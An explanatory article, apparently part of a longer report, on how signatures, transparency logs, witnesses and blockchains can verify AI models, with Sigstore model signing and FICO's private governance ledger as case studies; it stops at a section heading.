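# Blockchain-based proposals for AI accountability and governance: what they add and who uses them

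## What signatures, registries, public logs and blockchains each prove

Blockchain-based AI accountability covers various proposals for recording facts about AI systems on shared ledgers, so that outsiders can check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust. A blockchain is an add-only record in which many computers agree on the order of entries, with no single operator. The best-known examples are Bitcoin, which records payments, and Ethereum, which also runs programs. The recorded facts include which file a company released as its model, what data went into it, which chips ran it, who is responsible for an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision), and how much a developer owes the people who supplied data or computing power. The proposers include FICO, a credit-scoring company that keeps a private ledger of how it builds models; cryptocurrency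 start-ups that want to pay strangers to train models; and Ethereum developers who have designed a public register of agents.

The word "blockchain" covers several tools. The Bank of Canada staff paper *Blockchain Revolution Without the Blockchain* (2018) concludes that most of the proposed benefits come from conventional ones such as encryption and smart contracts, which are programs that run by fixed rules and can move money. It adds that even applications that need a distributed system might do better with a differently designed database.

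Suppose a hospital wants to run a medical AI model on its own machines. It downloads the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from a public website. A testing laboratory has published a favourable report on a model with the same name. The hospital wants to know whether its copy is the model the laboratory tested, who made it, and whether the maker's claims about it are true.

### Hashes and signatures

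A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short fingerprint, 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256 function. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build two different files that share one. If the laboratory printed the model's hash in its report, the hospital can compute the hash of its own download and compare the two. A match shows that the hospital has the same file the laboratory hashed. The comparison relies only on the mathematics, but the hospital must also trust the place where it found the hash, since an attacker who swaps the model on a website can swap the hash beside it.

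To sign the file digitally, the developer uses a pair of keys, keeping one secret and publishing the other. Software hashes the file and combines the result with the secret key to produce a short code, the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Because nobody can produce this code without the secret key, a valid signature proves that the key's holder approved exactly this file. The hospital still has to trust that the public key belongs to the right developer, that nobody has stolen the secret key, and that the developer is honest.

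A signature also doesn't prove when a document was signed. A company could sign a document today and date it last March. It could also sign two contradictory safety reports and send one to its regulator and the other to its customers, and both signatures would be valid.

### Trusted registries

Most systems connect a key to a name through a trusted registry, a list that one accountable body keeps and others rely on. Company registers work this way, as do certification authorities, the firms that vouch to web browsers that a key belongs to a particular website. A registry entry proves only that the registry's keeper made it.

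Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a server where people look up each other's encryption keys by email address. The operator emails a link to the address, and whoever receives the link may set the key. This lets one trusted operator handle identity checks and spam with very little code, but users have to trust the operator, whoever controls the operator in future, and its security practices. A malicious or hacked server could give a false key to one chosen victim with almost no chance that anyone would notice.

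### Transparency logs and the Merkle tree

A transparency log still has a central operator, but others can check what the operator does. The operator publishes every entry in an append-only list, and users reject any entry that comes without proof that it is on the list. The operator can still add a false entry, but the entry will be public and the operator cannot remove it later.

A Merkle tree keeps the proof short, so people can check one item without downloading the whole list. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards, defines how the tree is built. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. The operator signs the root.

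Their worked example has seven entries. To prove that the fourth is in the log, the operator sends three hashes: the hash of the third entry, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last three. The checker hashes the fourth entry itself, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the signed root. If the fourth entry were missing or different, the two would not match unless the operator had broken the hash function.

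Each level of the tree halves what remains, so doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, while sending the hashes of all the entries would take about 33 megabytes. Cloudflare's live dashboard *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* shows 1,537,260,727 certificates in a single working log, where a proof needs at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

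The same tree can show that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log held four entries, and it now holds seven. The operator sends one hash covering the last three entries, and the auditor combines it with the saved root. If the result equals the current root, the first four entries are unchanged. This is called a consistency proof. For a log of n entries, it needs at most ⌈log2(n)⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for the million-entry log.

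### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is the working precedent for these proposals. It is designed to expose false web certificates, which let an attacker pose as, say, a bank's website. A certification authority submits each new certificate to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period. Browsers can require these timestamps before accepting a certificate, and website owners, or services they hire, check the logs for certificates the owners didn't request.

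The logs do not stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate. Laurie and colleagues write that logs only make detection possible, and they calculate that an attacker could use a bad certificate for up to twice the permitted delay before anyone could find it in a log. After that, detection depends on somebody looking. SSLMate, a company that sells monitoring, keeps a 51-terabyte database of the contents of every log. In *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, its founder describes searching the database for certificates that lacked enough timestamps from approved logs.

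Certificate Transparency depends on the check inside the browser or app. In Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* pages, Google warns app developers that using its frozen lists of logs removes the protection, because those lists include two stand-in logs whose keys anyone can obtain. Anyone with those keys can make a certificate pass without entering it in a real log. Running costs are modest. Many logs now hold more than two billion certificates, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*. Tuscolo, the first log of a cheaper design, costs about $10,000 a year, according to Valsorda, who designed it.

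### Split views and witnesses

None of the mechanisms described so far prevents a split view, in which a dishonest log operator keeps two lists and shows the victim the one with the false entry and monitors the one without it. Each list has a valid root, signature and proofs, so neither audience can tell from its own copy that the other list exists. Laurie and colleagues therefore concluded that users still had to treat each log as a trusted third party. Browsers can make the attack harder by requiring timestamps from several logs, since several operators would then have to collude, but it remains possible.

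Independent witnesses come much closer to removing it. A witness is an outside party that stores the last signed root it saw from a log. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof, checks that the new list extends the old one, and adds its signature. Users then accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Valsorda set his key server to require signatures from two of three witnesses, which belong to Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad, and his own organisation, Geomys. Any two pairs drawn from three witnesses share at least one member, so an operator who wants two different lists accepted needs some witness to sign both, and an honest one would refuse. If users instead accept signatures from any three of ten witnesses, the operator could use three for one list and a different three for the other. Valsorda would therefore require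 monitors to see signatures from at least eight of the ten. Because three plus eight exceeds ten, any three witnesses a user accepts would include at least one that the monitors also see.

Witnessing takes few resources. The witness stores one root per log, the proof is under a kilobyte for most logs, and in Valsorda's system the extra delay is under a second. He added the log and witnesses in fewer than 500 lines of code. He has an interest as a designer of these systems, but the code is public and the service is running.

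Witnesses do not check what a log's entries mean. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness to a log of device software cannot tell whether the software is legitimate, so someone who understands the subject still has to read the log. Witnessing is also a young practice. At the time of that post, there were 15 dedicated witness devices with custodians around the world, all tied to the reputation of a single team, TrustFabric, whose web page describes its production witness as still in preparation.

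Outside checking already works at scale without a blockchain. Google logs the hash of every version of every module that passes through its server for the Go programming language, and Go's download command verifies a proof for each one. *Auditing Key Transparency*, by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, describes how Cloudflare audits WhatsApp's log of its users' encryption keys. Under the IETF's July 2026 draft *Merkle Tree Certificates*, every certification authority would log what it issues, and a certificate would consist of the authority's signature, cosignatures from other parties who check the log, and an inclusion proof.

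### Blockchains

A blockchain makes a split view harder because no single party owns the record. Participants send signed entries to a network of computers, which groups them into blocks. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, so a change to an old block would break every later link. The computers follow a consensus rule to agree on the next block. In Bitcoin, they compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. In Ethereum, they lock up deposits, and a computer that signs two conflicting blocks loses part of its deposit. Showing two histories to two audiences would therefore require control of a large share of the network's computing power or deposits, whereas a log operator needs only a second list and compliant witnesses.

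*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of what this offers AI. Most of the survey's 25 contributors are members of the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group spanning Cornell Tech, Yale, Princeton and other universities, and IC3's industry and foundation partners paid for the work. Several contributors work at blockchain companies, including Ava Labs, Offchain Labs and Flashbots, all of which IC3 lists among the companies that involve its members. Ari Juels, one of the two editors, is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, which sells data services to blockchains. The survey is still sceptical in places. It includes a chapter on its own field's misconceptions and describes the integration of AI and crypto as being at a very early stage. Its doubts deserve more weight than its enthusiasm because they run against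 its funders' interests.

Allen and colleagues compare a blockchain to a public bulletin board with two guarantees. Every viewer sees the same finished record, and every valid entry eventually gets in, even if some of the computers running the blockchain try to keep it out. Witnesses come close to providing the first guarantee, since they can catch an operator who rewrites a log, but they don't provide the second because they cannot make the operator accept an entry.

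The two guarantees require every validator (a computer that takes part in consensus) to re-execute every transaction, and the fees users pay ration that work. Wüst and Gervais (2017), in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, put Bitcoin at about seven transactions a second, compared with peaks of more than fifty thousand for Visa's central system. Newer chains are faster, but none has room for the training data or weights of a large model. Projects therefore use anchoring, which means putting a file's hash on the chain and keeping the file elsewhere. The hospital can then have a permanent hash of a dataset that it cannot obtain. Allen and colleagues found that users of existing systems often cannot reach the underlying training data.

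A blockchain can also serve as a witness for a conventional log. In *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*, a developer copied the state of the log kept by the software-signing service Sigstore to Ethereum. This left the signatures and the log unchanged and added a single agreed record of the log's state, so that a user can check that the entry they see is the one everybody else sees.

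Permissioned ledgers sit between a database and a public chain. Only organisations admitted by a central body may write to them or maintain them. Because the participants are few and known, the software can use quicker methods of agreement, so throughput is higher than on a public chain. Outsiders, though, have to trust the members not to collude, and may not be able to read the record at all. Collusion is hard if ten rival banks run the ledger, which gives outsiders some reason to trust it. A ledger run entirely by one company is in effect a slower database, because the company can rewrite the history whenever it likes.

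### The oracle problem

None of these tools can verify that an entry was true when someone made it. For blockchains this is called the oracle problem, after oracles, the services that bring outside data onto a chain. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can guarantee that a figure came from a particular weather website, but not that it was raining. Their AI example is a camera that signs its pictures. Someone can display an AI-generated image on a good screen, photograph it with the camera, and get a valid signature for an "authentic" photograph. Recording that signature on a blockchain makes the false claim permanent.

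An AI developer that writes "we trained on licensed data only" to a blockchain proves only that it made the statement by a certain date. Even a complete and accurate list of the training data would not establish how the model behaves, because the training procedure matters too, and randomness in training usually prevents anyone from repeating the run and getting the same weights. A record that a model gave a certain answer also doesn't prove that the model produced it. Proving that requires computationally intensive cryptography or a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can sign statements about what it ran.

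Wüst and Gervais describe a dilemma for supply chains. Somebody has to record that goods reached the warehouse. If the parties do not trust that person, the ledger is worthless, and if they do, an ordinary shared database would be enough. The argument is strong, but it leaves out the common case in which people enter the truth at the time and want to change it later, after an accident or a lawsuit. A record that nobody can alter or backdate guards against this, though it cannot detect an entry that was false when it was made. Witnessed logs give the same protection.

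### When a blockchain is necessary

Their paper is better known for a flow chart of six questions, which works as a test:

1. Does the application need to store data? If not, it needs no database of any kind.
2. Do several parties write to the record? If only one does, an ordinary database is faster and a blockchain adds no guarantee.
3. Is there a third party that everyone trusts and that is always online? If so, let it keep the record.
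4. Does everyone know who the writers are? If not, an open, permissionless blockchain fits.
5. Do all the writers trust one another? If so, a shared database is enough.
6. Does the public need to verify the record? If so, use a permissioned ledger that anyone can read, and otherwise a private one.

Gerard (2018), in a reply also titled *Do you need a Blockchain?*, considers the chart mostly plausible but too optimistic about blockchains. Even the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center published an essay, *Do you really need a blockchain for that?*, which says that if a standard database meets the need, "you'd be insane to use a blockchain".

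For AI, the test often ends at the second question, because a developer that records its own training runs is a single writer. But the hospital distrusts that developer, so an ordinary database under the developer's control would not reassure it. Wüst and Gervais discuss a similar case, in which a creator publishes the hash of a work on a public blockchain to show later that the work existed by that date. They note that a trusted body such as a patent office could do the same job. A lone developer therefore has good reason to want an outside timestamp, but much less reason to build a blockchain.

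### The case for public blockchains

Supporters' best argument for blockchains is that the operator of an ordinary log can refuse an entry. Every log needs an admission rule to keep out spam. Certificate Transparency logs, for example, accept only certificates that trace back to a recognised authority. Whoever sets the rule can come under pressure from a government or a large customer. A small laboratory might be unable to publish a damaging test of a powerful company's model if the only log belongs to that company's cloud provider. A public blockchain replaces the admission rule with a fee. Anyone can open an account without registering, and no single party can block an entry or delete it afterwards.

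A smart contract can also hold a buyer's money and release it once the seller has delivered, without a bank or court. This suits strangers in different countries who trade small amounts of data or computing power. It works best when the contract itself can check delivery. Wüst and Gervais thought that people could probably exchange digital goods without a mediator, while disputes over physical goods would still need one.

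Allen and colleagues make a narrower case. AI agents can already make payments through conventional financial systems, so they do not need a cryptocurrency wallet to pay automatically. A public chain can add neutrality, meaning that no intermediary can treat an agent's payment differently from a person's or suppress it. Allen and colleagues call on the industry, which has mostly shown only that its own systems work, to measure their advantage over centralised payment systems. Public chains also have drawbacks, since everything on them is visible by default and there may be nobody to appeal to when a payment goes wrong or a harmful program keeps running.

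The argument for censorship resistance therefore depends largely on whether anyone would want to block the record. It has little force for a company that publishes evidence of its own good conduct, because no one is trying to censor it. It is much stronger for anonymous contributors, critics, and people whom banks will not serve.

### Five questions for any proposal

Five questions follow, and they apply equally to a start-up's token and to a government's register.

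1. What claim does the record contain? "This file has this hash" is a claim that anyone can check. "We trained this model responsibly" is not, whatever ledger holds it.
2. Who might cheat, and when? A thief who swaps a file calls for a signature. A developer who edits its history calls for an outside timestamp, and one who lies at the moment of entry calls for an inspector. If one person can pose as a thousand reviewers, known as a Sybil attack, the system needs some way to tell people apart.
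3. What would signatures, a trusted registry and a witnessed log achieve without a blockchain? This is the standard of comparison, and a spreadsheet is not.
4. What does the blockchain add to that? The candidates are one agreed view with no operator, entry without permission, and payment by fixed rules.
5. Who relies on the result? A relying party is a person, firm or authority that would decide differently if the check failed. Certificate Transparency has one in every browser that turns away an unlogged certificate. A record that no hospital, regulator or buyer ever consults may be tamper-proof and still change nothing.

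## Signing model files without a blockchain: Sigstore and OpenSSF

The hospital from the previous section wants to know whether the model it downloaded is the one its maker released. The conventional answer is for the maker to sign the files. Since 2025, two linked open-source efforts have offered free tools for signing AI models without a blockchain. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, defines the signature's format. Sigstore, one of its projects, runs public services that issue and log signatures.

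Signing is an old technique, but few people used it for models. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, published in 2023, examined 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found signed changes in 132 of them, or 0.21%. Hinds and Torres-Arias, two of Sigstore's leaders, write in *sigstore, blockchain vs transparency logs* that the signing rate in open-source communities is typically below 5%. They blame the trouble and cost of keeping a secret key safe for years. Sigstore's main idea is to do away with the long-lived key.

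### How signing and checking work

A developer who signs a model through Sigstore runs one command, which carries out five steps.

1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and writes a manifest, a list of file names with their hashes.
2. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account. If an automated build system does the signing, it presents its own identity. Either way, the login provider returns a short-lived token that shows who logged in.
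3. The tool creates a fresh pair of keys and sends the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority. Fulcio returns a certificate that ties the new public key to the login identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
4. The tool signs the manifest with the secret key, which nobody needs again.
5. The tool sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof.

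The tool then packs the manifest, signature, certificate and proof into one small file that sits beside the model. A checker also needs evidence that the developer signed while the certificate was valid, because it will have expired long before most people download the model. The first version of Rekor supplied a signed timestamp itself, and the second version relies on a separate timestamp service.

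To check its copy, the hospital runs the same tool, which hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. The tool verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate, confirms that the certificate comes from Sigstore's authority, and checks the log's proof. It also compares the identity in the certificate with one the hospital typed in. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the check on one of IBM's Granite models. It succeeds at first, then fails with a signature mismatch after the demonstrator deletes a single configuration file.

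The check is useful only if the hospital enters the identity of the signer it expects, because anyone with a Google or GitHub account can produce a valid Sigstore signature. This step is easy to overlook. IBM's *Signature verification* page gives the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and names IBM's own login service as the provider that must authenticate it. The hospital therefore trusts IBM's website for the address, IBM's login service for the account, and Sigstore for the certificate and the log.

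### What the OpenSSF specification covers

The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification defines the format of the signature file. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, one signature covers the whole manifest, which can list weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers (the files that govern how a model splits up text). Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat notes, users could then combine signed files that were never meant to work together, and every signature would still be valid.

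The format also allows optional annotations, which OpenSSF plans to use for training data sources, the hardware used and compliance information. These would be the developer's own statements, much like the development records FICO keeps on its private ledger, and a signature would show only who made them.

OMS does not require Sigstore's login method. A publisher can also sign with a plain key, a self-signed certificate, or a certificate from a company's own certificate authority. These signatures protect the files equally well, but the file that accompanies the model holds only a key or certificate, with no entry in a public log. A publisher can therefore create a valid OMS signature without anyone outside being able to notice.

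### Who signs, and who checks

Version 1.0 of the signing library came out in 2025. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommended that every machine-learning pipeline sign its models through Sigstore by default. Adoption since then has been patchy.

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the companies that host models. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and marks them with a "Signed" badge. The check it describes uses NVIDIA's own public certificate and does not consult Rekor. Customers can detect a swapped file, but no public log would expose forgeries made with a stolen NVIDIA signing key. NVIDIA illustrates the badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the copy, but customers still have to trust that NVIDIA took the right files from Meta.

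Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, tried signing models as they were uploaded. Uploaders used their usual tools, and the site signed the model in the background under their account identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this as an integration in one place and an experiment and a prototype in others, so it is weak evidence that Kaggle signs models routinely.

Hugging Face matters more, because so many open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) reach users through it. Its own signing feature is older and uses GPG, a tool that requires users to look after their own keys. Users can sign the changes they make to a repository, and the site marks those changes as verified. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, a 2024 comparison, found that Hugging Face did not publish its users' GPG keys, so outsiders could not check the signatures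 themselves and had to accept the site's mark.

On June 8, 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Changelog* that automated build systems could publish models by proving their identity at each upload instead of using a stored password. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that this kind of login makes signed records easier to produce because the site receives a verified identity with every upload. But some software registries offer the login without the signed records, and the login alone gives downloaders nothing to check.

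IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints (saved versions of its open-weight model) that it puts on Hugging Face. It still calls model signing experimental and warns that the feature may change.

Sigstore's model validation operator checks model signatures on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. When someone starts a program with a particular label, the operator first verifies the model's signature, and the program does not start if verification fails. Programs without the label start unchecked. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presented the operator as an early proof of concept, and Red Hat has since included it in a commercial product. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a July 2026 paper that proposes its own system, still describes enforcement at the point of download as manual.

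Nobody appears to have published a count of how many people verify a model's signature before running it. The nearest figure comes from *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, a pre-registered 2026 study that ran 2,114 trials of assistants, built on six models, installing research software. The assistants opened signatures or similar evidence in 16 trials and checked it in none. The study recommends building the check into the software that runs the assistant, since no model checked unprompted. Web browsers made Certificate Transparency effective in the same way, by checking on the user's behalf.

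### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature protects a model file only against changes made after signing. Google, which helped to build the library, says the guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If an intruder alters the weights before they are signed, the altered weights still receive a valid signature.

A stolen login has a similar effect, because Fulcio issues a certificate to anyone with a valid token. Short-lived certificates are supposed to limit the damage, but they have failed at least once. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the security company Chainguard, describes a flaw the company found in Sigstore that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

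The log is meant to catch such thefts, because a forged signature leaves a public entry that the rightful owner can spot. Until recently, some owners could not realistically check the log. Engineers on AICR, an NVIDIA software project, wanted to watch Rekor for signatures made in their release system's name. The first version of Rekor could not be searched by that kind of identity, so they would have had to read every entry, and they measured their scan at about 50 times slower than the log's growth. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the second version makes reading about a hundred times faster, so one machine can keep up. Sigstore released that version in October 2025, but in mid-2026 Sigstore's public settings still sent most other software to the first one.

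A signature also gives no evidence about what data went into a model or whether the model is safe. In *Pickle Scanning*, a page on dangerous file formats, Hugging Face says that a signed change on its platform guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. Even a full copy of the weights would not be enough to show that a model is safe. Allen and colleagues write that no generally effective method exists for finding a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model.

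That limit is also the best argument for signing. Engineers can look for sabotage in an ordinary program by reading its source code, but nobody can usefully read the numbers that make up a model. Users who can't inspect a model have more reason to check who made it and whether anyone changed it before it reached them.

### Most people run a copy that the maker never signed

Large models need expensive hardware, so people who run them on their own machines usually download a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Volunteers or small companies typically make these copies. The original developer's signature can't verify them because quantization changes the files' bytes and therefore their hashes.

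Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could redo a model's quantization and get an identical file, which would prove that the quantized copy came faithfully from the original. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, and examined the 198 that contained model files. None recorded enough information to do this. The original weights and calibration data were available for 148 of them, but none recorded the full build environment, which includes the compiler and processor type.

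These details change the result because quantization software divides the weights into small blocks and searches for a scale for each one. The scale is a multiplier that lets a small set of whole numbers approximate the original weights. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. This tiny difference can lead the search to a different scale, and the file then contains different bytes even though nobody has tampered with it.

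Some of the copies can be reproduced. Liu and Tsai picked four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. Once they supplied the compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the model, they matched seven of eight files on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on every platform they tested and worsened perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by only 0.06%.

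The volunteer's signature on the quantized copy would not show that the copy is safe, because a dishonest volunteer could insert a backdoor and still produce a valid signature. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever makes the copy should sign a list of all the inputs, so that anyone can repeat the quantization and compare hashes. This check would still miss an original designed to become harmful only after quantization. A hospital with the necessary skills can avoid relying on the volunteer by downloading the signed original and quantizing it itself.

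Putting the copy's hash on a blockchain would not solve this problem, because the copy is linked to the original by repeating the calculation, which a ledger does not do.

### The same hash on a public blockchain

Allen and colleagues reject the idea that recording a model's history on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy, but they accept that a developer can store an open-weight model's hash on a chain as a permanent reference for users. The developer would hash the manifest and send the result in a transaction from its own account.

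If Sigstore is working properly, the hospital learns little from a hash on a blockchain that it could not learn from a signature. The blockchain adds more when Sigstore fails, and the mildest failure is an outage. Sigstore aims to keep Rekor, its signature log, available 99.5% of the time, which allows for about 44 hours of downtime a year. During an outage, developers could not log new signatures, but they could still post hashes to a blockchain. Users could still check old signatures because the proof is distributed with the model.

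Collusion is a more serious risk because Sigstore runs both the certificate authority and the log. Intruders or dishonest insiders who controlled both could issue a certificate in IBM's name, sign a doctored Granite model, and show the hospital a false version of the log (a "split view"), while IBM found nothing wrong in the genuine one. Google wrote at the library's launch that Sigstore makes split-view attacks impossible, but a log without independent witnesses cannot guarantee that. In October 2025, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* still described built-in witnessing as coming soon. NVIDIA's later documentation lists it as a feature of Rekor v2, which most software was not yet using.

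Outside oversight of the log is also less independent than it looks. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* names Purdue University as the operator of a monitor that checks that Rekor only ever adds entries, and Torres-Arias, who co-leads Sigstore, works at Purdue.

A hash on Ethereum would expose the attack on the hospital, since the doctored model would not match the hash that IBM had posted. Developers can also keep Sigstore and use the chain as a witness. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes a smart contract that accepts a new state of Rekor only with Sigstore's signature and a consistency proof. The contract runs on Scroll, a cheaper network that settles its records on Ethereum. The system's developer prefers this to ordinary witnesses because a government could order a few named organisations to cooperate, or an attacker who controls the victim's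 network could block the honest ones. Both are real weaknesses, but having witnesses in several countries reduces the first. If the client rejects any log state without enough signatures, blocking witnesses only prevents installation.

Hinds and Torres-Arias concede that decentralisation is a clear advantage of blockchains, but give reasons for not using one. Some of these are weaker for AI models than for software in general. Fees would burden volunteers who sign every build of a small program, but a company that releases a few models a year would have to post only one short hash for each. Their point about access is stronger, because many applications reach Ethereum through a central provider such as Infura. A hospital that asks one provider for IBM's hash is trusting that provider much as it would trust Sigstore. The developer of the Ethereum witness avoided this by writing software that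 verifies the chain's state itself, but the hospital would have to run it.

The larger drawbacks of using a blockchain involve keys and identity. Posting to one requires a wallet, and therefore a long-lived secret key of the kind Sigstore set out to eliminate. If someone steals a developer's login, the company can shut the account, and Fulcio will issue no more certificates for it. A thief who has the wallet key can keep posting hashes from the company's address indefinitely, unless the company has set up a smart contract that lets it replace the key.

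A blockchain address also doesn't identify its owner. The hospital would have to learn which address belongs to IBM, most likely from IBM's website, where it already finds the email address for checking Sigstore signatures. An attacker who controlled that page could replace either one. A developer worried about collusion at Sigstore can still sign with Sigstore and also post the manifest's hash on a blockchain as a second reference. This works if the developer protects the extra key and its users learned the blockchain address before the attack.

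## Recording how a model was built: FICO's private ledger

A signature on a finished model shows who released it, but not how they built it. If a bank refuses a loan because of a model's score, a regulator may ask what data the model learned from, whether anyone tested it for bias, and who approved it. FICO, whose credit scores most large US lenders use, records this information on a private blockchain for the models its data scientists build.

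### From a tracking document to a ledger

The ledger automates a procedure that FICO already had. In 2010 Scott Zoldi, now the company's chief analytics officer, introduced the analytic tracking document, a written plan for each new model. Zoldi (2019), in *Going Beyond Bitcoin*, describes the banking practices that prompted it. A data scientist would work alone to choose a model's variables. When that person left, the company typically deleted their files, and nobody could say for certain how the model worked.

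The tracking document states what the model is for, which data the team may use, which tests the model must pass, and what counts as success, such as a 30% improvement in fraud detection on card payments made online or by phone. It also names who will build and check each part. The team negotiates these terms, and everyone signs the document.

FICO then breaks the document into tasks and enters them on the ledger. A scientist who needs a variable for how much a cardholder has spent in the past hour, for example, can reuse code from FICO's stock of approved variables, adapt it, or write something new. The ledger records which option they chose, who did the work, which tests they ran, which manager approved the result, and Zoldi's subsequent sign-off. For each scientist who develops a model, a second checks the work and a third approves it. According to FICO's *How to Use Blockchain to Build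 Responsible AI*, no model is released until the team has completed every requirement on the ledger.

The record remains useful after release. In Zoldi's example, if a change in the law made variable #51817 suspect, FICO could search the ledger for every deployed model that contains it. The ledger also holds the limits for monitoring a model in use. FICO's *More Than an Audit Trail* gives an example using latent features, the intermediate quantities that a neural network computes between its inputs and its score. The developers might expect two of these features to be active together 1% of the time within any hour, and set the acceptable range at 0.5% to 1.2%. The monitoring software reads that range from the ledger and alerts staff when the model leaves it. Since the developers fix the range before release, nobody can loosen it unnoticed to avoid alerts.

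FICO applied for a US patent on the system in September 2018 and received it in February 2023. The patent shows that the examiner accepted the idea as new, but not that the system is secure.

### Who runs the ledger and who can read it

Accounts differ on which software FICO used and when it started. In Global Finance's *Managing Internal AI Innovators*, the interviewer tells Zoldi that FICO began using a permissioned version of Ethereum in 2017. The London Blockchain Conference's report on Zoldi's 2024 talk says the team had used Hyperledger Fabric, an open-source permissioned ledger, for eight years. Zoldi's most specific account, in Blockworks' *FICO's Blockchain Usage — Now Patented — Boosted Firm's Accountability*, dates the first trials to 2018 and regular use to 2019. Fabric is more likely than Ethereum because the patent application includes a sample record from it.

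The records are private, but Zoldi told the London audience that FICO can open them to anyone who needs to see them, such as a regulator. FICO therefore decides what an outsider sees and when. Zoldi's 2019 article explains how a bank's governance team or a regulator could use the ledger to confirm that someone had reviewed every variable. But neither the articles nor the interviews mention an audit that used the ledger this way, or an outside organisation that keeps its own copy. In July 2023, FICO (2023) said it was making the system broadly available to clients through its commercial platform, but did not say how many used it.

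### Could FICO rewrite the record?

Zoldi and Rahman's patent application, *Blockchain for Data and Model Governance* (2020), calls an unauthorised change to the record "practically impossible" because a tamperer would have to alter every later block in every copy. That is hard when rival organisations hold the copies. But the application also says that trust in a permissioned ledger depends on the real-world relationship between the parties. If FICO runs all the computers, it is the only party, so there is no such relationship to rely on.

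If a regulator opened an inquiry into an old model and the company discovered that nobody had run the bias test, its managers could add a false record that the model passed. Administrators would edit the old block, recompute the hashes from that block onward, and replace all the copies. Permissioned ledgers have no computationally intensive puzzle like Bitcoin's, so an ordinary computer could redo the hashes and signatures for a million small blocks in a few minutes.

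The scientists' signatures are a bigger obstacle, since the company cannot forge one without the scientist's secret key. But a company that admits every member to its own ledger also issues the certificates that tie keys to names. It could create new keys in its employees' names and sign the old entries again, and the forged chain would pass every internal check.

Nothing suggests that FICO has done this, but a regulator, or a bank in a dispute with FICO, would have to take the company's word for it. The ledger was supposed to reduce the need for that trust.

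The ledger protects better against individual employees. A scientist who skipped a test cannot add it later under an earlier date without help from the people who run the ledger's machines. Most of Zoldi's examples involve employees who leave, forget a step, or change an approved variable without permission.

### What a signed database would do instead

FICO could get the same protection against its employees from a conventional database. Each scientist would sign their entries, the database would require signatures from three different people, and the release software would reject any model without them. An internal transparency log would add proof that nobody had removed an entry. Git, which most software teams already use for version control, links each saved change to the previous one by its hash and lets developers sign their changes. Zoldi and Rahman's design already stores the blocks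 alongside the code in a version-control database.

A dishonest owner could rewrite any of these records too, but an outside party holding a hash could detect the change. When FICO delivers a model to a bank, it could include the hash of the latest block, which reveals nothing about the contents. In a later dispute, the bank could ask FICO to produce a chain that leads to the same hash. A chain with an altered entry would lead to a different hash.

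The bank could do the same with a Merkle tree built over an ordinary database. This would suit FICO better because it could show the bank one approval with a short proof and keep the other entries confidential, whereas checking a plain chain means going through its blocks. Independent witnesses or a public blockchain could also hold the hash. FICO's articles describe none of these steps, although any of them would support the claim of immutability better than the private chain does.

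FICO fails Wüst and Gervais's test at the second question, whether several parties write to the record. It has about 300 data scientists, but they all work for the same company and so count as one party.

### FICO's argument: the ledger disciplines staff

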